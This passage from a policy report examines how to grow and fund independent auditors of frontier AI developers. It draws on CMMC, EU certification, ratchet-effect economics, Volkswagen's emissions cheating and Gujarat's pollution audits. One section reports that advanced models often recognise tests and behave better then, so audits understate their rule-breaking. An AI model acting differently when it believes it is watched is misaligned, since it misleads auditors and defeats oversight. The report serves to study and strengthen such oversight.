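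The supply of assessors had meanwhile grown quickly. In an August 2026 letter, The Cyber AB (2026) counted more than 110 assessment organisations and more than 1,100 assessors. The number of assessors had risen about 74 percent in eight months. The Cyber AB expected to have enough by the end of 2028, when the original rollout would have been complete. Its forecast may be optimistic, because its role depends on the programme. Still, the growth suggests that a believable deadline can draw people into a new profession, at least one with a fixed checklist and established training courses.

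### Why the Pentagon suspended it

On 13 July 2026 DoD suspended Phase II and the later milestones. It told contracting officers to remove outside assessment requirements from open solicitations "as soon as practicable" and from existing contracts at their next option or scheduled change, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026). Contractors must still meet the security standard and assess themselves, and the government continues some spot checks.

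The official explanation was mainly about small companies. Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* quotes Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, blaming "prohibitive compliance costs and unacceptable bureaucratic burdens." Davies also called CMMC "structurally incompatible" with a rapid expansion of the supplier base in a memorandum, according to *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* (Ramish and Prince, 2026).

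Much of that cost does not go to assessors. DoD estimated that an initial Level 2 assessment would cost a small company about $102,000, with roughly $31,000 going to the assessment organisation and the rest to the company's own preparation. The Small Business Administration put the total as high as $594,000, including the systems and services a company needed to buy to comply. If a larger supply of assessors halved the $31,000 fee, a company facing that higher total would save about $15,500, or less than 3 percent.

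Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause* summarises press reports on 997 replies to the department's request for information, 509 of them from the defence industry. Respondents often complained about software licences, specialised systems, documentation and uncertainty about which information needed protection. Some also complained about assessment fees. Hive Systems sells CMMC services, but these complaints are consistent with CSIS's point that critics often confuse the cost of an assessment with the cost of meeting a standard that has applied since 2017.

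A related explanation is that companies were not ready to be assessed, which would have left some assessors without work. Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* suggests that companies' difficulty with the existing standard was probably part of the motive for the halt. In August, *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reported that contractors doubted their own self-assessment scores even as those scores reached a record high. The surveys behind such claims mostly come from vendors that sell compliance help, so they have an interest in finding that contractors need it. One vendor, CyberSheath, found in October 2025 that only 1 percent of contractors were fully prepared. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) covers newer surveys from CyberSheath and another vendor,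 Kiteworks.

Others blame a shortage of assessors. In *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the Pentagon cited the shortage alongside costs. Before the pause, experts interviewed by Host (2026) for *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* wanted thousands of assessors instead of around a hundred, though the lower figure seems to count organisations rather than people. Mondaq's *DoD Audit Flags Weaknesses in Cybersecurity Certification Vetting Heightening Compliance Risks* reports that some companies were booking assessments months ahead.

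GAO counted assessors but did not measure their workload, which would help to settle this. The nearest substitute is The Cyber AB's total of about 2,000 Level 2 certifications since early 2025. Over roughly nineteen months, that is some 1,260 a year, which is 12 percent of DoD's lower estimate of the need and about six for each of the 211 teams. At that rate, the average team was idle half the time if an assessment occupies a team for one month, and fully booked if it takes two.

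Assessors can be idle in spring and severely short in supply by autumn, because companies tend to wait until a deadline is close. The main reason for the suspension seems to be the cost of meeting the old standard, which would have remained a problem even with ten times as many assessors. But the shortage probably made the November deadline more daunting. CSIS thinks Phase II might have required many waivers to keep procurement moving.

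DoD could first have limited Level 2 to companies that held the sensitive information, which would have reduced the cost and number of assessments. CSIS reports that large contractors were demanding Level 2 from small subcontractors whose work did not involve that information, in case it later did. DoD could also have started with the contracts whose loss would do the most damage and added the others as assessors became available.

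The department's reform task force has since considered something similar. It first met on 16 July and had 60 days to review the programme. According to Hive Systems, the task force's options by late October included clearer guidance for assessors, better marking of sensitive information, credit for other security certificates and a narrower restart of Phase II. None had been approved. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that Davies also wants less reliance on assessments made at a single moment.

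In the meantime, DoD relies largely on self-assessment, which had already failed. The Cyber AB admits that its own self-assessment was less rigorous than the government assessment that followed. It blames a conflict of interest that applies to most companies, in which staff who report security gaps to their managers may appear to be reporting their own poor work.

The suspension also hurt the firms that had prepared for the deadline. About 80 percent of assessment organisations are small businesses, and they had already waited through a three-year delay while DoD wrote its rules. The Cyber AB warns that they would not survive another long gap unless existing certificates keep their value and assessments continue. The Cyber AB has an interest in saying this, but the warning is plausible. If those firms close, Phase II will restart with fewer assessors and with investors who have seen the government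 abandon a deadline.

### How Europe kept its certifiers in work

The European Union faced a similar rush over medical devices and gave relief while preserving demand. Private organisations called notified bodies must approve most higher-risk devices before sale. A stricter regulation that applied from May 2021 required these bodies to apply for designation again and manufacturers to replace their old certificates by May 2024 at the latest.

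By late 2022 the EU had designated only 36 notified bodies under the new rules. Manufacturers held about 23,000 old certificates and had filed roughly 8,100 applications for new ones. The notified bodies had approved about 2,000 of these applications, and at that pace they expected to have issued about 7,000 certificates by May 2024. About 17,000 of the old certificates would expire in the first five months of that year, and hospitals risked losing devices that doctors still needed.

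The backlog arose partly because there were too few notified bodies, but also because manufacturers applied late and many of their applications were incomplete. More reviewers could not have approved unfinished applications, just as more CMMC assessors could not have certified companies with insecure networks.

Regulation 2023/607, adopted in March 2023, extended the transition to the end of 2027 for the highest-risk devices, including most implants, and to the end of 2028 for the others. To get the extra time, manufacturers had to apply to a notified body by 26 May 2024 and sign a written agreement with it by 26 September 2024. Their devices also had to keep meeting the old rules, without significant changes in design or purpose, and could not pose an unacceptable risk.

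Because of those conditions, the postponement brought in orders for notified bodies, which could hire staff in 2024 because they held signed agreements for work in later years. The Pentagon's suspension had the opposite effect, since it removed the assessments from contracts and left assessors to guess when clients would return. But the European postponement also lets some devices stay on sale under the older, weaker rules until the end of 2028, more than four years longer than first planned, and manufacturers that had paid for early approval lost much of their advantage over those that had waited.

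The EU was less careful with its 2023 battery regulation. It required larger companies to check their supply chains for social and environmental risks in the mining of materials such as cobalt and lithium, and to have a notified body verify their policies. The duty was due to start in August 2025, but weeks beforehand the EU postponed it to August 2027, partly because the verifiers were not yet in place. Companies got the extra two years without having to sign up with a verifier, so the delay gave would-be verifiers more time but did not bring them clients.

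An AI law could copy the medical-device conditions. If there were too few auditors when a deadline arrived, a developer could get an extension only if it signed a contract with an auditor, paid a deposit and gave immediate access to its records. The contracts and deposits would help finance the additional auditing capacity needed.

### Half a market in each state

In the United States, separate laws are creating the supply of AI auditors and the demand for them. California will set standards for independent verification organisations and certify them under SB 813, but SB 53 does not require developers to hire one. Illinois requires annual audits but does not require the auditors to be accredited. An organisation certified in California may therefore get most of its clients because of the Illinois requirement.

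That could work reasonably well, because both states' laws cover the same few developers. It would work better if Illinois recognised the Californian certificate, or if California adopted the governor's November recommendation to require independent testing and verification. The Assure Act, proposed in California in December 2026, is too new for an audit firm to plan around.

Other bills would do less. AB 1405, introduced in California in 2025, would require AI auditors to register with the state, which would publish the list and accept complaints about them. A registry is cheap and lets a regulator see how many auditors exist, but registration doesn't show that an auditor is competent. Virginia's HB 797 concerns a study of the subject. A study doesn't create demand for auditors, but it could produce a useful count of qualified people before anyone sets a deadline.

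The draft Great American AI Act, a federal proposal, goes much further. CAISI would license auditors, and developers would undergo audits twice a year. This schedule would require about 61 qualified people, under the earlier assumptions of eight developers and 24 person-months per audit. With a single federal licence, auditors would not need separate approval in each state.

Licensing could itself become the bottleneck. In late 2025, 28 organisations were waiting for CMMC approval, equal to 30 percent of the number already authorised. CAISI would have to examine applicants using staff it also needs for testing models. A provisional licence would help by letting organisations with a record of serious work start under supervision while CAISI completed its review.

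The draft also has a three-year sunset, after which provisions lapse unless Congress renews them. If the sunset ended the demand for audits, a firm that spent a year hiring staff and obtaining a licence would have only two years to recover the cost from fees. Legislators understandably want to revisit rules for a technology that changes this fast, and they could do so by letting the audit methods expire after three years while keeping the duty to be audited.

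### Which tools add auditors

Most of these bills deal with approving auditors, which is only one way to increase the supply.

| Tool | What it contributes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | Tells clients and regulators who is competent | Slow approval can hold back qualified people |
| An overseer of auditors | Finds and corrects poor audits | Competes with auditors for the same experts |
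| Procurement | Creates paying clients without a new law | Officials can withdraw it by memorandum |
| Public funding | Pays for staff before fees arrive | Depends on yearly budgets |
| Training | Adds people | Takes experienced auditors away from audits |
| Liability protection | Gives developers or auditors a reason to take part | Can protect careless work |

Accreditation adds capacity only when clients stay away because they are unsure whether auditors are competent. It can also reduce capacity. The Cyber AB complains that each CMMC assessor must pass a government background investigation that takes several months, even though most assessors will rarely see sensitive information. It proposes commercial background checks and teams of two assessors instead of three. The smaller teams would immediately increase the number of possible teams by half, as the table of workloads shows, but they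 might also miss more problems.

Some background checks on frontier AI auditors are justified, because they may see model weights or details of dangerous biology. But a regulator could start the checks a year before the audit duty applies and accept clearances granted by other agencies. Experience requirements also need care. A lead CMMC assessor must have at least five years in cybersecurity, five in management and three in assessment or audit. Few people could show three years of frontier AI audits, because Brundage and colleagues count work from 2025 among the first such audits.

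Someone must also check the accreditor. DoD's inspector general found gaps in the process for authorising CMMC assessment organisations, according to Mondaq. In American financial auditing, a public board has inspected audit firms since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. A similar board for AI would need experts who can judge whether an audit was sound, and there are few of them. If it hired ten of the sixty auditors in the earlier example, it would take away about 63 person-months of auditing a year, enough for two or three audits. It might do better to start with a small permanent staff and borrow reviewers from audit firms that do not work for the company concerned.

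Procurement is the quickest way to create demand for audits, since a government that buys AI can make an audit a condition of the contract. CMMC did this, but its suspension showed that this demand can disappear quickly. Audit firms would have more reason to invest if a contract requirement came first and a statute replaced it on a stated date.

Public money can reduce the risk that the date will slip. Suppose an audit firm can hire a team for $3 million a year and expects to sell four audits at $1 million each. If the legislature postpones the duty, it sells none. The firm breaks even only if the chance p that the duty starts on time satisfies 4p = 3, so it must be at least 75 percent confident. Now suppose the government promises to buy two audits from the team if it postpones the duty. The condition becomes:

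4p + 2(1 − p) = 3

This gives p = 50 percent. The promise costs the government nothing if the duty starts on time. If the duty starts late, the government pays $2 million and gets two audits, provided it has a legal right of access to something worth auditing. The promise would also make each postponement slightly more expensive for the people who decide on it.

Grants to the audited companies make more sense for CMMC than for AI. CSIS suggests ten-year loans for small contractors and notes that Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon already offer grants that can cover CMMC costs. Frontier developers can afford their own audits, so grant money would do more good if it paid for auditors' salaries, test development and computing power not donated by developers.

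Liability protection could apply to developers or to auditors. An early version of SB 813 encouraged developers to volunteer for certification by offering some legal protection to those that obtained it. This might bring auditors clients without a mandate, but it would also make a certificate from a lenient auditor valuable. The alternative is to limit what an auditor owes after an honest mistake. Illinois defines catastrophic risk partly by damage above $1 billion, and a small nonprofit could not insure itself against a claim of that size. A cap on damages could keep such organisations in the market, but it should not cover auditors who hid what they found or ignored obvious evidence.

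### A small profession with rare skills

CMMC had to apply a fairly standard check to tens of thousands of companies. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers to audit, but each audit needs people who can design new tests, interpret a model's behaviour and work with a company's most sensitive secrets. A course on 110 fixed requirements can produce many CMMC assessors, but there is no equivalent course on how to tell whether a model is hiding an objective.

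Funding auditors directly is realistic because there are so few clients. If a qualified AI auditor costs $500,000 a year in salary, equipment and overheads, $30 million would pay for all sixty in the earlier example for a year. The same amount would cover the assessors' fees for fewer than 1,000 of the 80,000 defence contractors. Even with funding, though, new auditors would need time to gain experience.

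New auditors would probably learn most by working beside experienced ones, which would at first reduce the number of audits completed. Suppose twenty of the sixty auditors each spend a quarter of their time on trainees. Supply falls by 20 × 0.25 × 6.3, or about 32 person-months, and the workforce can complete 14 audits that year instead of nearly 16. Training therefore has to start before the audit duty takes effect. If a legislature waits until audits are missed, training more auditors will further delay the audits already due.

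AI systems can do some of the audit work, as The Cyber AB proposes for parts of CMMC assessments. Software can already search transcripts and run large numbers of tests. But an auditor who uses a developer's own model may miss the same problems it does, so a model from another company should repeat at least a sample of the work. People would still have to decide which tests matter and whether the evidence supports the developer's claims.

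Staggering audit deadlines would reduce the number of auditors needed. Eight audits of 24 person-months each take 192 person-months. If every developer needs a report in the same quarter, that work requires 64 people, before allowing for leave or conflicts of interest. Spread evenly over the year, it requires 16. A regulator could assign each developer a different month, which would avoid the rush that medical-device certifiers faced in 2024 and give auditors steady work. However, with so few possible clients, an audit firm would lose a large part of its income if one left.

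## Keeping companies and auditors from holding the requirement down

An audit firm with only a few clients has good reason to keep them happy, and a developer that pays for its own audit would usually prefer an easy one. A developer may also want the next requirement to stay low. If the regulator decides how much to tighten the requirement based on companies' last results, a company that does well makes its own next requirement harder to meet.

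### The ratchet effect

Economists call this the ratchet effect, and scholars of Soviet planning described it in the 1950s. As Bhaskar explains in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, a factory that met or exceeded its target got a higher one in later years, so its manager had less reason to work hard. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, analysed how a manager weighs higher rewards now against the higher targets that follow.

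A simple model shows how strong the effect can be. A company earns b for each unit above its target and loses b for each unit below it. After each year the planner closes a share λ of the gap between the target and the result:

Next target = this year's target + λ × (this year's result − this year's target)

If the company produces one extra unit this year and then returns to its old level, it earns b at once. Next year's target is higher by λ, which costs the company λb. The target then drifts back down, so it is higher by λ(1 − λ) in the second year, λ(1 − λ)² in the third, and so on. At an interest rate r, a loss n years away counts for 1/(1 + r)ⁿ of its size today. The losses form a geometric series:

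Later losses = λb/(1 + r) + λ(1 − λ)b/(1 + r)² + … = λb/(r + λ)

Value of the extra unit = b − λb/(r + λ) = b × r/(r + λ)

With λ = 0.5 and r = 0.1, the extra unit is worth 0.1/0.6, or one sixth of b. A bonus of $60 is worth $10 because, in present value, the company loses about $27 of it next year, $12 the year after and smaller amounts later. The same fraction applies to a lasting improvement, so one more unit every year would be worth $110 today under this target, compared with $660 under a fixed one.

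The result is worse if the target can rise but never drift back. One good year then raises the target by λ permanently, which costs the company λb/r, or five times the bonus. The company would lose $300 over time to earn $60, so it would do better to avoid an unusually good year. A requirement that falls only by formal decision works this way if the regulator bases each step on companies' own results. If the statute fixes the steps in advance, λ is zero and the problem disappears, but the regulator can no longer learn from what companies achieve.

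The planner could compromise by lowering λ or by revising the target less often. If λ were 0.1, the extra unit would keep half its value. If the planner kept λ at 0.5 but revised the target every five years, using the five-year average, a company would keep about 55 percent of the value of an improvement. Both options would slow the schedule, and AI changes a great deal in five years.

### Hiding ability, and showing it off

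In *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983) studied a planner who must infer a firm's productivity from its results and cannot commit to next year's terms. If a productive firm reveals its ability, the planner will set terms next year that leave it no surplus, so the firm may pose as a less productive one, giving up some profit now to keep some later.

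A productive firm compares what posing as weak costs this year with what it saves next year. If posing costs $3 million now and saves $5 million next year, which is worth $4.5 million today, the firm hides its ability. If the planner raises this year's bonus until posing costs $5 million, the firm reveals its ability. At bonuses between these two levels, a productive firm sometimes hides its ability, so the planner can't tell from a poor result whether a firm is weak. If half of all firms are productive and half of those pose as weak, one in three firms with poor results could have done better.

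Freixas and colleagues found that, under a fairly natural condition, the planner should offer a first-year bonus at least as generous as the one that would be best if the relationship lasted only a year. An AI regulator could do something similar by promising that a developer's new test method will not lead to a stricter requirement for that developer for, say, a year. The drawback is that the regulator would know of a better safeguard during that year but could not fully use it.

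Companies may also invest too little because they expect relief. *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations* (Kleit, 1988) considers rules such as car standards, which companies can meet cheaply only if they start years ahead. If they start too late, enforcement becomes so expensive that the government may prefer to give way. In Kleit's model, however, a company that is unsure of relief still invests. If last-minute changes cost three times as much as early ones of the same size, a 50 percent chance of relief in the model's final year reduces early investment by only 20 percent, while a 90 percent chance reduces it by 69 percent. An occasional postponement may therefore do limited harm, but regular postponements could stop most preparation.

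An industry that acts together has a similar incentive to hold back. Yao (1988) modelled this in *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control*. Puller (2006) reports in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* that Yao showed an industry invests too little if the regulator cannot commit to a standard and does not know how much the industry could innovate.

Competition can reverse the incentive, because a company that can meet a strict standard more cheaply than its rivals may innovate and then ask for stricter rules. Puller compared one company with two competitors in a numerical example. The innovation figures are in arbitrary units, and the last column gives the share of the possible social benefit that regulation achieves.

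| Companies | Can the regulator commit to a standard? | Innovation | Benefit achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | 0.12 | 98% |
| One | No | 0 | 83% |
| Two | Yes | 0.10 | 100% |
| Two | No | 0.08 | 99% |

In Puller's model, a single company stopped innovating when the regulator could revise the standard afterwards. Two companies both kept innovating, because each knew that the other might innovate and push the standard up. But this depended on keeping the new technology private. When 80 percent of each company's advances leaked to its rival, neither innovated. Puller warns that the results depend on the model's particular equations and numbers.

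Some companies have used innovation to push standards up. The oil company Unocal showed California's air regulator in 1991 that refiners could make cleaner petrol fairly cheaply, and the regulator adopted a standard that overlapped with Unocal's pending patent. Unocal did not announce until 1995 that it would collect royalties, and courts later let it charge infringing refiners 5.75 cents a gallon. The cleaner petrol benefited the public, but the regulator had relied on a company that was hiding its interest in the outcome. DuPont's motives are less certain. It planned to stop making CFCs ahead of schedule, and Puller reports that some analysts thought it hoped to speed up regulation and hurt rivals that lacked good substitutes.

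### Whether the ratchet effect appears in practice

Experiments and surveys give mixed results on ratchet effects. In a laboratory experiment, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (*Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, 2011) found substantial ratchet effects when there was no competition in the labour market. Competition nearly eliminated them, whether market conditions favoured firms or workers.

In *The Ratchet Effect*, Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2020) used nine annual surveys of managers from 2011 to 2019 and found strong evidence that targets rose after good performance, as the theory assumes. Yet managers who had performed well tended to find the next target easier. The researchers therefore reject the ratchet effect for this group. Superiors may have raised these managers' targets by less than their performance had improved. The pattern was stronger where long-term commitments were more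 credible, which fits the theory's emphasis on promises.

Managers and their employers work together for years and can reward each other in many ways. A regulator and an AI developer have fewer such ties, so the survey offers only modest reassurance. Still, it suggests that raising a target after good results doesn't have to discourage effort if the company trusts the regulator not to take back all of the gain.

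### How developers could slow the auditors

With a readiness trigger, a developer could perform well itself and still delay a stricter step by slowing the auditors, who depend on it for access, data and often computing power.

As Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026, developers negotiate the terms of evaluations in private and have substantial leverage over them. Assessors who want access to the next model may feel pressure to soften their findings, although the agreements of autumn 2026 strengthened some assessors' right to publish.

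Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI must get independent evaluations, but only to the extent that they can find qualified assessors, as Brundage and colleagues note. A signatory that would rather avoid evaluation therefore benefits from a shortage of assessors and has little reason to help the profession grow.

These incentives suggest that a developer might withhold access to delay a stricter rule, but none of the documented cases establishes this. Anthropic gave a safety reason for its redactions to METR's autumn assessment, and a company may limit access because it fears leaks. Competition could also lead a developer with well-organised records to welcome strict audits that its rivals would struggle to pass. By Puller's logic, that incentive would weaken if developers shared the methods that make audits easy to pass, although sharing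 them would probably make everyone safer.

A regulator could look for delays that grow as auditors approach the threshold. If a developer usually answers requests for records in ten days but takes forty once auditors can supply 350 of the required 384 person-months, the regulator should ask why. It should also ask about a cut in free computing just before a trial of a new test.

A backstop date limits how much a developer can gain by delaying. If a stricter step would cost the developer $10 million a year, avoiding it forever is worth about $100 million at 10 percent interest. If the backstop comes eighteen months after auditors would otherwise have been ready, delay is worth at most $15 million. The drawback is that the step may take effect when auditors really aren't ready, through no one's fault.

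An independent body should decide whether the trigger has been met, and it could keep a public log of access requests. If a developer had caused a delay, the body could count the auditing capacity that would have existed without it. This work takes experts away from auditing, and they would sometimes have to judge whether a security objection was genuine. A mistaken finding of obstruction could tighten the requirement before anyone could properly check compliance.

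The regulator can also base targets on the best performer, so that one company cannot keep the requirement low by holding back. Japan's Top Runner programme has set efficiency standards for appliances and other products this way since the late 1990s, using the best models on the market. For AI, each developer's target could be the best result among the other developers. If four developers' monitoring systems catch 80, 70, 60 and 55 percent of planted violations, the leader would have a target of 70 and the rest a target of 80. The leader could improve to 85 without raising its own target.

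Basing the next target on the best result works badly if companies agree to hold back, as the American government accused the Detroit carmakers of doing in the 1960s. A handful of developers could coordinate more easily than a large industry. The best result may also come from a model with unusually simple uses. And a developer that shared its monitoring method would face a higher target itself, because its rivals' results would improve. A long lead time and an allowance for different uses would reduce these problems, but companies would then argue over the allowance.

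### Passing the test and missing the aim

A company can also pass the test for a strict requirement without meeting the requirement. From model year 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the official laboratory test from clues such as steering position, speed and air pressure. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

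The official test could not detect this. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, although both passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly met the limit on the road, so faulty instruments were an unlikely explanation.

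Volkswagen first blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found they still emitted too much. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after EPA refused to approve its 2016 diesel models, and said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software behind it. It later pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, on top of a settlement of up to $14.7 billion to compensate owners, buy back cars and reduce pollution.

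Cars were emitting more on the road than in the laboratory, so in 2017 the European Union added road tests for new types of car alongside its laboratory tests. Road results vary with traffic and weather, so at first the road tests let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides. A test that is harder to game may therefore need a looser limit if its results vary more.

AI models can develop a similar gap between their behaviour in tests and in ordinary use without anyone programming it. Since 2025, developers and outside evaluators have reported that advanced models often write in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test, and that some behave better when they write this. In some experiments, models misbehaved more when researchers suppressed their internal recognition of tests. The models may have learned this recognition during training, because test scenarios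 tend to be tidier or stranger than ordinary work.

An audit can badly understate how often a model breaks its rules, even if the model recognises only some of the tests. Suppose a model breaks its rules in 1 percent of the tests it recognises and in 10 percent of all other situations. If it recognises 80 percent of the tests, the auditor will measure a rate of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10, or 2.8 percent. In ordinary use, the rate would be close to 10 percent.

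Auditors can look for this by comparing how the model behaves when its reasoning mentions a test with how it behaves when its reasoning doesn't. The comparison misses cases in which the model recognizes a test without writing that down. A better check is to build tests from records of real use and compare the results with what monitoring finds after release. That requires protecting users' private data, and real use contains few examples of the rarest and most dangerous requests.

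Developers can also train a model on a published test until the score means little. The usual defence is to keep some tests secret and replace them often, though good tests take skilled people a long time to write. Secrecy is also less fair to developers, who cannot easily challenge a test they have not seen. Brundage and colleagues recommend protecting audit criteria from gaming while giving companies structured opportunities to correct factual errors. An auditor could disclose each secret test after its last use.

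### When the client chooses and pays

An honestly run test is of little use if the auditor misreports the result. The best evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where a court had ordered highly polluting plants to get yearly environmental audits. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. There were safeguards on paper: a firm could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

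Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system in a two-year experiment with the state regulator. They randomly assigned about half of the 473 plants they studied around Ahmedabad and Surat to the new system.

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
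| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Fee for an audit | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat measurements | None for checking auditors | A random 20 percent of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees |

The researchers also sent independent teams to measure pollution at some plants in the usual system. There, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed that the plant met the standard. For particulate air pollution, auditors reported violations at 7 percent of plants, while the independent teams found them at 59 percent, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025).

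Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to file a false report of compliance. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement cannot be due only to better auditors. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely plants differ. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The share of readings that met the standard hardly changed.

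Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues expect the changes to depend on each other. Without random assignment, for example, an auditor known for leniency would still attract future clients, even if someone else checked the readings.

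Two warning signs appeared before the experiment. Too many readings fell just below the legal limit, and some auditors sold reports for 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. An AI regulator could also watch for suspiciously low prices. If METR's single investigation needed $400,000 in API credits, a firm that offers a full frontier audit for $50,000 is unlikely to be performing one.

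Gujarat later changed its scheme to reduce conflicts of interest. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require random assignment of auditors and forbid financial ties with the companies they audit. But the rules leave fees to later guidelines and still include audits assigned by a project's own developer. Mongabay India reports that nearly half the posts at the state pollution boards were vacant, so there may be nobody to act on an honest report of a violation.

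### What Gujarat's remedies would cost in AI

Paying auditors properly was the most obvious expense in Gujarat. The new fee was 21,000 rupees more than plants had paid on average. Over the 163 audits in the first year, the increase came to about 3.4 million rupees, or nearly $70,000, not counting the repeat measurements. A central pool for AI would be larger but affordable. Sixteen audits at $1 million each would cost eight developers $2 million apiece, or 0.4 percent of revenue for a company at the Illinois threshold of $500 million. The greater risk is that whoever controls the pool punishes an auditor by paying late, or that a legislature lets the levy lapse.

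Brundage and colleagues discuss paying auditors through pools or levies, or having insurers pay them, since insurers want accurate estimates of risk. The evidence is thin, so they do not yet recommend one model. Illinois has already chosen to let developers pick their own auditors, the model that worked badly in Gujarat. If fees cannot depend on the result, a developer cannot offer more for a favorable audit, but the auditor still hopes to be hired again.

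Random assignment is harder with so few auditors. A regulator would have to exclude anyone with a conflict of interest and draw separately for each subject, because some assessors specialise in deception and others in biological risks. A new auditor also needs time to learn how a company works. If a first audit takes 30 person-months instead of 24, and every audit goes to a new team, the 378 person-months in the earlier example would cover only 12 of the 16 required audits. If each team kept its assignment for three years and six audits, the average would be 25 person-months and the same staff could complete 15. Auditors would have to be accredited before entering the draw, because a developer should not have to accept an incompetent one.

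It would be better for the regulator to repeat a random fifth of the tests within every AI audit than to repeat one whole audit in five. An auditor in Gujarat who falsified one reading at each of ten plants had an 89 percent chance that the random checks would cover at least one of them. If the regulator repeated one whole audit in five, an AI auditor who completes two audits a year would have only a 36 percent chance of a check that year. If it instead repeated a fifth of the tests in every audit, an auditor who falsified ten tests in a single audit would run about the same risk as the one in Gujarat. Assuming testing takes half of each audit's 24 person-months, this would add about 38 person-months a year, compared with 96 for repeating four whole audits.

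## A worked schedule for frontier AI audits

Repeat tests and planted defects use the same scarce auditors as the audits, so a legislature needs to know whether all three fit into one schedule. The illustrative schedule below covers eight frontier developers and assumes a legislature adopts it in early 2027. Auditors can supply 378 person-months a year, as in the earlier estimate.

### The four steps

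| | Framework and reports | Yearly limited audit | Two moderate audits a year | Continuous oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents, open records to auditors | One AAL-1 audit of the most capable model | Two AAL-2 audits of the company | A resident team of 12 that may examine anything |
| Auditing needed | Almost none | 192 person-months | 384 person-months | 1,152 person-months |
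| Readiness test | None | Enough qualified staff | Enough staff, who find 60% of planted defects | Enough staff, who find 80% of planted defects |
| Latest start | 1 July 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 | 1 January 2031 |
| Relief | None | One six-month extension, with a signed audit contract | Cyber and biological risks only, for six months | Smaller teams, for six months |
| Who decides | The legislature | A technical panel on readiness, the regulator on relief | The same | The panel on readiness, five of seven board members on relief |

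Each audit duty starts six months after the panel certifies readiness, or on the latest start date if that comes sooner.

The framework and reporting duties mostly copy existing law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks and lists measures in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside those in California, New York and Illinois. Illinois developers must send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). They must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The illustration adds a duty to open records to auditors, because the later steps depend on it.

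Twenty-four person-months per developer is generous for the limited audit. If an auditor costs $500,000 a year and supplies 6.3 usable person-months, as assumed earlier, the estimated AAL-1 price of $300,000 to $600,000 pays for about 4 to 8 person-months. Auditors could spend the remaining time on reviews after a new release or a serious incident, which Brundage and colleagues want alongside periodic audits. Without such reviews, auditors would examine only one in three major models from a developer that released one every four months.

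Judging by staff numbers alone, two moderate audits a year look feasible almost immediately. Repeating a random fifth of the tests raises the need from 384 to about 422 person-months, and supply passes that by mid-2027 even if it grows only 25 percent a year. The requirement to find 60 percent of planted defects is harder to meet. The panel should run its first trial in 2027 so that auditors who fail have time to improve and try again before the 2029 date.

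### If the supply of auditors grows half as fast

Suppose the legislature expects supply to grow by 50 percent a year and it grows by only 25 percent.

| 1 January | Person-months a year at 50% growth | At 25% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 378 | 378 |
| 2028 | 567 | 473 |
| 2029 | 851 | 591 |
| 2030 | 1,276 | 738 |
| 2031 | 1,914 | 923 |
| 2032 | 2,870 | 1,154 |

The slower rate does little harm to the yearly or twice-yearly audits, since supply still exceeds what both require. It matters a great deal for continuous oversight, because supply passes the required 1,152 person-months in the third year, around October 2029, at 50 percent growth, but not until the last days of the fifth year at 25 percent. The three designs for setting a start date then give very different results.

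| Start of continuous oversight | At 50% growth | At 25% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date of 1 January 2030 | On time, with enough auditors | On time, with 64% of the auditors needed |
| Readiness trigger alone | April 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Trigger with a backstop of 1 January 2031 | April 2030 | January 2031, with 80% of the auditors needed |

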